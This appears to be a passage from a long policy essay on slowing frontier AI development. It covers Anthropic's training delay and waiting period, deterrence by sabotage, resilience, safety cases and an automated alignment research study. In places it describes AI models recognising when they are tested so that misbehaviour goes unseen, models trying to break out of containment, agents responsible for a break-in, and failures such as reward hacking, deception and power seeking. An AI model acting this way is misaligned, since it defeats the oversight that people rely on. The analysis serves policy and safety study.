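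Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed a training run by "more than a month", and it listed the delay as a business risk. Tech Trenches accepts that some run probably was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Embedded evaluators could check the dates in future, if Anthropic lets them see its training schedule.

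Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Not all of his rivals have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### The waiting period

Anthropic's other new measure applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

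A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. In the table, each model builds its successor, and work on the successor starts only when the wait ends. The building times are invented.

| Time to build a successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 240 days (33%) | 270 days (50%) |
| 60 days | 74 days (23%) | 120 days (100%) | 150 days (150%) |
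| 15 days | 29 days (93%) | 75 days (400%) | 105 days (600%) |

If companies waited 90 days before using each new model to help make the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, however quickly AI systems learn to build their successors. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Either would give people some time to study each model before it is used this way.

In practice, staff and older models can keep working during the wait, so the delay would be smaller than in the table. Amodei's proposed rule also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements that each fall short of that. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because a better way to make a model follow instructions can also make it more useful for research, and Anthropic currently decides which projects qualify.

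Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain, and they are based on companies applying the wait to every improvement. He supports the idea but thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view a domestic slowdown cannot replace an international one.

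### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He proposes a federal law based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they start to train it and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it. They disclose serious incidents.
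- A government agency or a licensed third party tests the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period prevents AI from building its successors without people involved.
- The government can block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

Five months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for mandatory testing and a power to block the release of unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The newer proposal also covers training and internal use, where European law is weak and the Hugging Face attack began.

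Lawmakers could instead write the fifth principle as a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Lifland prefers such a cap, while Amodei prefers capability levels. A cap is easier to audit because inspectors can count chips and hours, whereas competent experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable given the current science, though he still wants the government to have the power to block a dangerous model. But to enforce a cap, auditors would have to tell capability research from safety research, and a company could label one as the other.

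### OpenAI's ceiling on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The two argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood its decisions. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

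To measure capability they propose perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the first piece of text a probability of p₁, the next piece p₂, and so on for N pieces, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

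OpenAI will publish its own scores, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. An agreement could set a numerical limit on it, which most proposals for AI lack. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, partly because models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and 2², or 4, although both predict the passage equally well. Companies could solve this by agreeing on a common unit, such as the letter, and a common set of texts.

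The other weakness is harder to fix. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

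### Can self-restraint last without a law?

Anthropic's history gives reasons to doubt that voluntary slowdowns work. In the summer of 2022, it finished training its first Claude model and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* describes. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

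In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

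Voluntary slowdowns also face the free-riding problem. Fudan University summarises a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, with verification, on the grounds that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Altman and Brockman say that a company that slows down cannot tell whether others are doing the same.

The financial pressure has also grown. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, it has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of this. A company with bills of that size needs new products to sell. UA.News reports that Amodei says only a law can make every company comply.

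People can support voluntary steps without claiming that they are enough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company tries out and improves as problems appear. He thinks policymakers should encourage this, because waiting until the science is mature could take decades, and detailed rules written too early could be badly designed. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a test of this kind. If its staff can separate safety work from capability work in practice, Congress can more confidently require other companies to do the same, and competitors will find it harder to call the rule unworkable.

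Other companies have also copied some measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies like Anthropic's. Amodei attributes part of this copying to recruitment, because competitors adopt a practice when candidates say they chose Anthropic for it. California and New York later passed laws that require large developers to publish such policies and report serious incidents. This sequence supports the first-mover argument, though lawmakers had other reasons to act. Both laws require disclosure, which takes little effort, and neither limits how fast a company may improve its models.

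### Do the leading companies gain from regulation?

Many critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to do this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that big laboratories with many lawyers can cope with strict rules and use them to keep others out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off. The critics gained another argument in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

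Amodei now says federal law should set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from negligence lawsuits. A company seeking protection from competition and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. His principles also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt unless they caught up with the leaders.

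The economist Alex Tabarrok argues instead that real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and are wary of the industry. This is a fair point about the present debate, but it is less reassuring about the years after a law passes, when officials would settle the technical details with the companies they regulate.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the lack of an agency makes capture more likely. In June researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Within a day the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using the models. Anthropic shut them down for everyone, and the public did not regain access to one of them for 18 days. The government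 published no details of its concern. Rasser argues that officials without a process for testing such claims may act on whatever a company tells them. He proposes an agency with safeguards against capture, which would also address part of Le Pogam's worry about officials.

The suspicion is a good reason to look closely at who writes the thresholds and licenses the auditors. A waiting period might still reduce the danger, since a rule can benefit the public and also be profitable for Anthropic.

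### Voters, Congress and the president

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 8 October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the speed is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it is too fast. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

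Other polls show that answers depend heavily on the question asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. These views fit together easily only if China slows down too or the American lead is large. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, but they split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee it.

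Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said they had agreed that guardrails were good. He has also signed an executive order under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but the White House has kept the details secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Neither the agreement with Xi nor the order commits him to slowing AI development.

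Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, which would take only four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin expects this to be hard unless public concern grows or the bill becomes much weaker.

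He therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as stronger export controls and better protection of model weights against Chinese theft. Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they had secured their existing ones. Such a law would require every American developer to do part of what Anthropic did voluntarily in November, and members of Congress could vote for it as a measure against China.

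## Deterrence and resilience without a global agreement

Governments could still lower the risk from AI if Congress passed no law and the United States and China signed no treaty. They could threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world with AI, or they could accept that AI will spread and get better at withstanding the harm.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state racing for sole possession of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would have a reason to attack because the leading state could dominate them if it kept control of its system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

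A government might start by secretly sabotaging the other side's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centres, and then attack them with weapons. The last steps would be attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down.

The threat works only if rivals can see how far a project has got and can disrupt it, and if both sides roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier projects are easy to disrupt because their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most developers is lax, and the chip supply is fragile. The main red line they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without people.

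Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep these conditions in place. States would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways a rival might see as preparation for a race. They would discuss their red lines and eventually allow inspections. Sabotage between great powers would do little to prevent misuse by terrorists, so the strategy addresses that threat by keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading.

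The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. But under MAIM, a state would strike before its rival had used its AI against anyone, rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat of sabotage can deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible.

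In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that peace lasted during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep order. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their case rests on the features of AI, not on the nuclear parallel, and that MAIM has to last only for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

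Iran's case offers little support for that transition. After the bombing in 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, so outsiders could see less of its programme than before. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### What rivals can see

Spies can count chips and data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also worries about false alarms. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

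Such mistakes could be common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of bidding for dominance each year, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Each year would then bring a 4.5% chance of a correct alarm and a 9.5% chance of a false one, so only about a third of alarms would be correct. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 2%, about 70% would be correct.

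Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI until the other side lets inspectors in, but that would be blackmail that states have good reason to resist.

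Even a government with good information might not know when to act. MIRI points out that companies automate their research a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. And if AI systems improved themselves very quickly, rivals would have almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this taking months or years. They also defend vague red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified the threshold, but no one has taken down the US power grid.

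That example is weaker than it seems, because no government takes down a rival's power grid as part of its normal business. AI companies have commercial reasons to automate more research every month, and a vague line is much harder to respect when they are constantly moving towards it.

### What sabotage can achieve

Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers keep earlier copies of a model and can return to the last undamaged one. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about AI, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

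The two-state example shows roughly how reliable sabotage would have to be. With p at 1%, a state gets 8 if both sides hold back and 9 if it races alone. Suppose a state whose project fails because of sabotage gets 4. Racing is then worse than holding back if sabotage succeeds more than 20% of the time. But if leaders value winning the race at 100 instead of 9, sabotage has to succeed about 96% of the time.

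This is a serious difficulty for MAIM because the belief that makes rivals willing to attack also makes the leader willing to take the risk. MIRI concludes that states would probably have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. It accepts, however, that cautious leaders might give up sooner. The RAND critics doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

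Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the race. A state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it ignores early sabotage and refuses to negotiate, other states at least learn its intentions. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. This is partly fair, since governments would spy on each other and fear each other's progress anyway. But a public doctrine of sabotage would also give officials plans and a reason to carry them out early in a crisis.

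In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tries to estimate how likely China is to use sabotage to slow the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% likely that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. All three estimates are personal judgements, and small changes in them make a large difference to the result, which would be 51% if each were 80%.

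Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, provide a little evidence about how officials might think. In their crisis exercises, participants who believed that the first country to develop very advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively, even if it had to bypass its usual procedures.

Mazarr would try to weaken that belief. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Both countries would also disperse and harden their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

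This advice contradicts MAIM. If data centres are exposed, a rival knows it could stop a dangerous project, but it is also tempted to attack in a crisis. Hardening the data centres removes that temptation but protects reckless projects as well as careful ones. The better choice depends on whether one is more afraid of a war over AI or of an AI system that nobody can control.

### The case for letting AI spread

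Mazarr's plan also calls for a broad programme to make society more resilient. The best-known argument for making resilience the main response to catastrophic AI risks is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and think that if they are right, drastic attempts to prevent superintelligence would do more harm than good.

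*AI as Normal Technology* proposes four kinds of resilience, according to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary. Governments would protect democratic institutions and civil society, build the technical and policy skills that good defences require, take steps that help however AI develops, and take some steps that make sense only if people remain in control of AI. The paper also treats better evidence as a policy goal in its own right, so it proposes funding research into which harms are happening.

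*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. According to the essay, governments neglect resilience because it requires ordinary policymaking to work better, and politicians find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than changes throughout society. The essay predicts that if governments do not invest in resilience now, they will end up with harsher and less effective measures.

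AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the essential material elsewhere. The article argues that control over chips is too leaky and temporary for this. AI also lacks the atomic bomb's sharp threshold, since even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while a slightly worse AI model is usually only slightly less useful. Companies, armed forces and criminals in a country without access to the best models could therefore still use weaker ones for most of what they want to do.

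The article proposes relying on bodies that already set rules for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is a sensible way to regulate an AI system that recommends drugs or helps fly an aircraft, but it is less clear which existing body would deal with a general system that escapes from its developer. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but describes the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

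Adam Thierer makes a more political case in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He argues that no major power will give up advanced AI while its adversaries pursue it, so bans and pauses are futile. He also warns that efforts to reduce one existential risk can create another, including war. This concern is reasonable, since MIRI's draft treaty allows members to bomb data centres as a last resort. Thierer prefers informal norms and constant communication between governments and developers, but he also wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. That would continue the race, which can also cause a war.

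### Koonin's three obstacles

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI. But in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that governments cannot control the development of more capable systems worldwide.

On verification, Koonin argues, like Afina and Lewis, that AI gives inspectors nothing physical to find. From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like running a weather forecast. Many smaller models can be trained unnoticed in this way, but frontier training uses so many chips that it is harder to hide.

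His second obstacle is self-interest. He argues that states keep agreements only when they require little sacrifice, and cites the disappointing results of climate agreements. He thinks an AI agreement would be even harder to keep, because a state that held back could also lose military power. He expects open democracies to comply while authoritarian states cheat. This argument is convincing if leaders think the danger from AI is small, but if they think it is large, restraint can be in a state's own interest, as in the assurance game.

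The third is that AI does so much good. Nuclear restraint meant giving up weapons, but AI restraint could mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields. Koonin thinks doctors, farmers and software developers would eventually force any government to lift limits on AI. His argument is strongest against broad, lasting restrictions. It is weaker against a limit on new frontier models, because people could keep the models they already use and most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

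Koonin would require American developers to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. He also recommends stronger defences for infrastructure, public funding for research into the internal workings of models, and a continued American lead. He wants narrow international agreements on subjects such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on nuclear command systems.

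Koonin models these on the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens, and anyone who designs a pathogen with AI still needs somebody to make the DNA. The check works because it applies to a physical product rather than the AI. Koonin notes that AI is already weakening the screening by helping people design sequences that aren't on any list. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems has no such checkpoint, so by his standard it would be hard to verify.

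Some experts who share his alarm disagree with his conclusion. In another paper for the same institution, the historian Niall Ferguson calls for a rapid US-China détente based on AI arms control.

### Resilience as adaptation

Resilience resembles adaptation to climate change, which limits the damage from warming rather than the warming itself. A city that builds a sea wall stays dry even if no other city builds one, and a hospital that repairs its software is safer even if no AI company has signed an agreement. Free-riding is much less of a problem than with emission cuts, nobody has to check that others comply, and a half-finished programme still helps. A repair to widely used software also protects everyone who installs it, much as German solar subsidies lowered prices for later buyers.

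Adaptation has limits, though. Governments combine it with emission cuts because unlimited warming would eventually overwhelm any defences, and poorer countries often cannot afford it. Defending against AI is also harder than defending against rising seas. Engineers can estimate how far the water will rise, but a capable attacker looks for the weakest point in the defences and gets better at finding it with every new model.

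Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers governments a selfish reason to pay for resilience. He compares the AI competition to a marathon and measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that isn't the first to build the most advanced system could therefore still do better than its rivals if it recovers better from these problems. He adds that resilience becomes more important as AI risks grow more severe and spread more easily from one system to another.

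### A system that defeats the defences

Critics worry most about a disaster that allows no recovery. For example, an AI system might find software flaws faster than people can repair them, copy itself to computers in many countries, and hide what it is doing. Many separate defences would then help little, because the same system could get past all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly answer that such a system is very unlikely. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists and disputes their reasons: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI without solving alignment. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we’re on track."

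But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to their predictions. The median is a poor guide to existential risk. A family that planned only for the median year would never insure its house against fire. Someone could accept their forecast as the most likely future and still think a 5% chance of something much worse deserves its own policy. Their best reply is that such a policy could itself do great damage, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands, in the 95% of cases where it turns out to be unnecessary. Weighing that damage against the risk requires numbers they do not give.

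Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Some incidents along the way could be very dangerous, but people would have time to learn from them, and his programme includes work on alignment and control. Koonin would say that prevention is not available, so governments should do what they can. Mazarr gives reasons to think the worst case is unlikely, and Koonin gives reasons to think nothing else would prevent it, but neither writer explains how people would regain control if it happened.

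*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the claim that AI will resemble earlier technologies, but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy recommendations may still be correct. It argues that unusually powerful AI would make it even more dangerous for democracies to slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks.

### Assumptions and the events of 2026

Deterrence by sabotage and resilience depend on different beliefs about AI, and in places on opposite ones.

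| Belief about AI | Deterrence by sabotage | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead could become decisive | Essential, since rivals would otherwise have little reason to attack | Harmful if true, since defenders might never catch up |
| Dangerous projects need large, vulnerable data centres | Essential | Not needed |
| Dangerous progress takes at least months | Needed, so that rivals can respond | Needed, so that defences can keep up |
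| People can contain a system that misbehaves | Not needed | Essential |

Progress in 2026 was fast, but so far it has looked more gradual than sudden. METR found the kind of speed-up at Anthropic that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Yet it gave Beijing no obvious moment to object, which supports MIRI's doubts about red lines.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model was a more direct test of resilience. Tripathi's *Securing Businesses in the Post-Mythos World* reports that Anthropic announced in April that the model could find and exploit software flaws much faster than the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, in which leading technology companies would use it to secure the world's most important software. This approach to resilience relied on keeping the model away from attackers for a while. Non-proliferation may therefore be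 most useful for giving defenders a head start, even if it cannot last.

That head start can be fragile. Two months later, a US government ban in June led Anthropic to shut down two models, which cut off customers who used them for defence. Immersive Labs' *Beyond Mythos* concludes that a business that relies on someone else's model for its security has a single point of failure. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about chokepoints, except that here defenders lost access.

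The Hugging Face attack complicates both proposals. The victim detected and survived the break-in, as advocates of resilience would hope, but OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. If agents like these damaged a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for American sabotage and retaliate.

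## What a pause would have to achieve

Most people who want to slow AI down want to give researchers time to work out how to make far more capable systems safe. Some ask for a year or two, as Amodei does, and others for the decades that MIRI's draft treaty might last. States could scrap their warheads without any new discovery, and power companies already know how to replace coal. An AI pause, however, would fail even if every party complied, unless researchers had found out how to make these systems safe by the time it ended.

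A pause also gains time only if it slows capability research more than safety research. Safety researchers need computers and capable models to experiment on, so a halt would slow them too. To use invented numbers, a halt that cut safety research to half its normal speed and capability research to a tenth would meet this condition.

| Safety work still needed, at normal speed | Length of the pause | Capability research done meanwhile, at normal speed |
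|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | About 10 weeks |
| 10 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| No amount is enough | No end | No limit |

In the second row, the pause reduces from ten years to two the amount of capability research developers do before the safety researchers finish. People who argue about pausing AI often disagree mainly about which row is right.

### What researchers would have to show

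People can usually check the work of a system less capable than they are. Researchers would have to show that a system more capable than its overseers does what those overseers intend, including in situations nobody has tried. Under a treaty, they would also have to convince outsiders. An engineer at OpenAI may have good private reasons to trust a model, but a Chinese official who must agree to let OpenAI resume training needs reasons he can check.

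Testing alone gives limited assurance that a model is safe. If a model passes n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of such situations. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 50,000, they need about 150,000 tests without a failure, all as realistic as the situations in which the model will be used.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell that researchers were testing it around half the time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, testers see it misbehave in 0.5% of all tests and can roughly correct for that. If it recognises 99%, they see it misbehave in 0.01% and conclude that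 it is a hundred times safer than it is. Even recognising half could be too many if those are the tests with the highest stakes.

### Safety cases

Other industries combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. The developer must make the argument, and a reviewer looks for its weakest step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training a model as well as releasing it.

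A developer could argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, because it cannot get out of its test environment, or because it reliably does what people want. The first argument fails as models improve. The second holds for longer, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way out its developers hadn't thought of. For superintelligence, the developer would therefore have to rely on the third argument, which requires the model to be aligned.

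OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026 and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI doubted that developers could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. The guidelines also describe evidence that an inspector could check. Developers would stop rewarding models for cheating, limit how often a model may recognise a test, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects something dangerous. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by staff or customers.

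OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI admits that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment", so during research it depends heavily on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, OpenAI learns that the barriers hold against those models, but much less about whether they would hold against a successor that is better at breaking out.

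OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may review these decisions. A rival government would want more assurance than these reviews provide. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

### Automated alignment research

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, of whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves.

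For each of ten kinds of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude then checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

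The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, or

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers used three to five public tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one test. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. They also excluded methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

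| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how people measure success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by group | 60% |
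| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the top method worked on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they learned from roughly 150 attempts per failure while the people could not revise their ideas.

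Work of this kind could continue during a halt. Training the small models for all 1,600 or so methods would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, at the rate that MIRI's drafters assume for a similar chip. That is fewer than in any single training run that their treaty would monitor. The treaty's technical body would still have to decide whether a new way of training models counted as banned research.

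But the agents were far more capable than the models they trained, and people worry about the reverse. One part of the study came closer to that situation by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the two models differ only slightly on a common capability index (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some alignment training. The researchers also chose the winning method with the same kind of automated audit that produced its final score.

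The agents also need a test to measure their progress, and there may not be one for failures that are very rare or appear only in more capable systems. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may show up only when a model works for days, so trying each idea for fixing them would take days instead of half an hour. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. They also did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally get.

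### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

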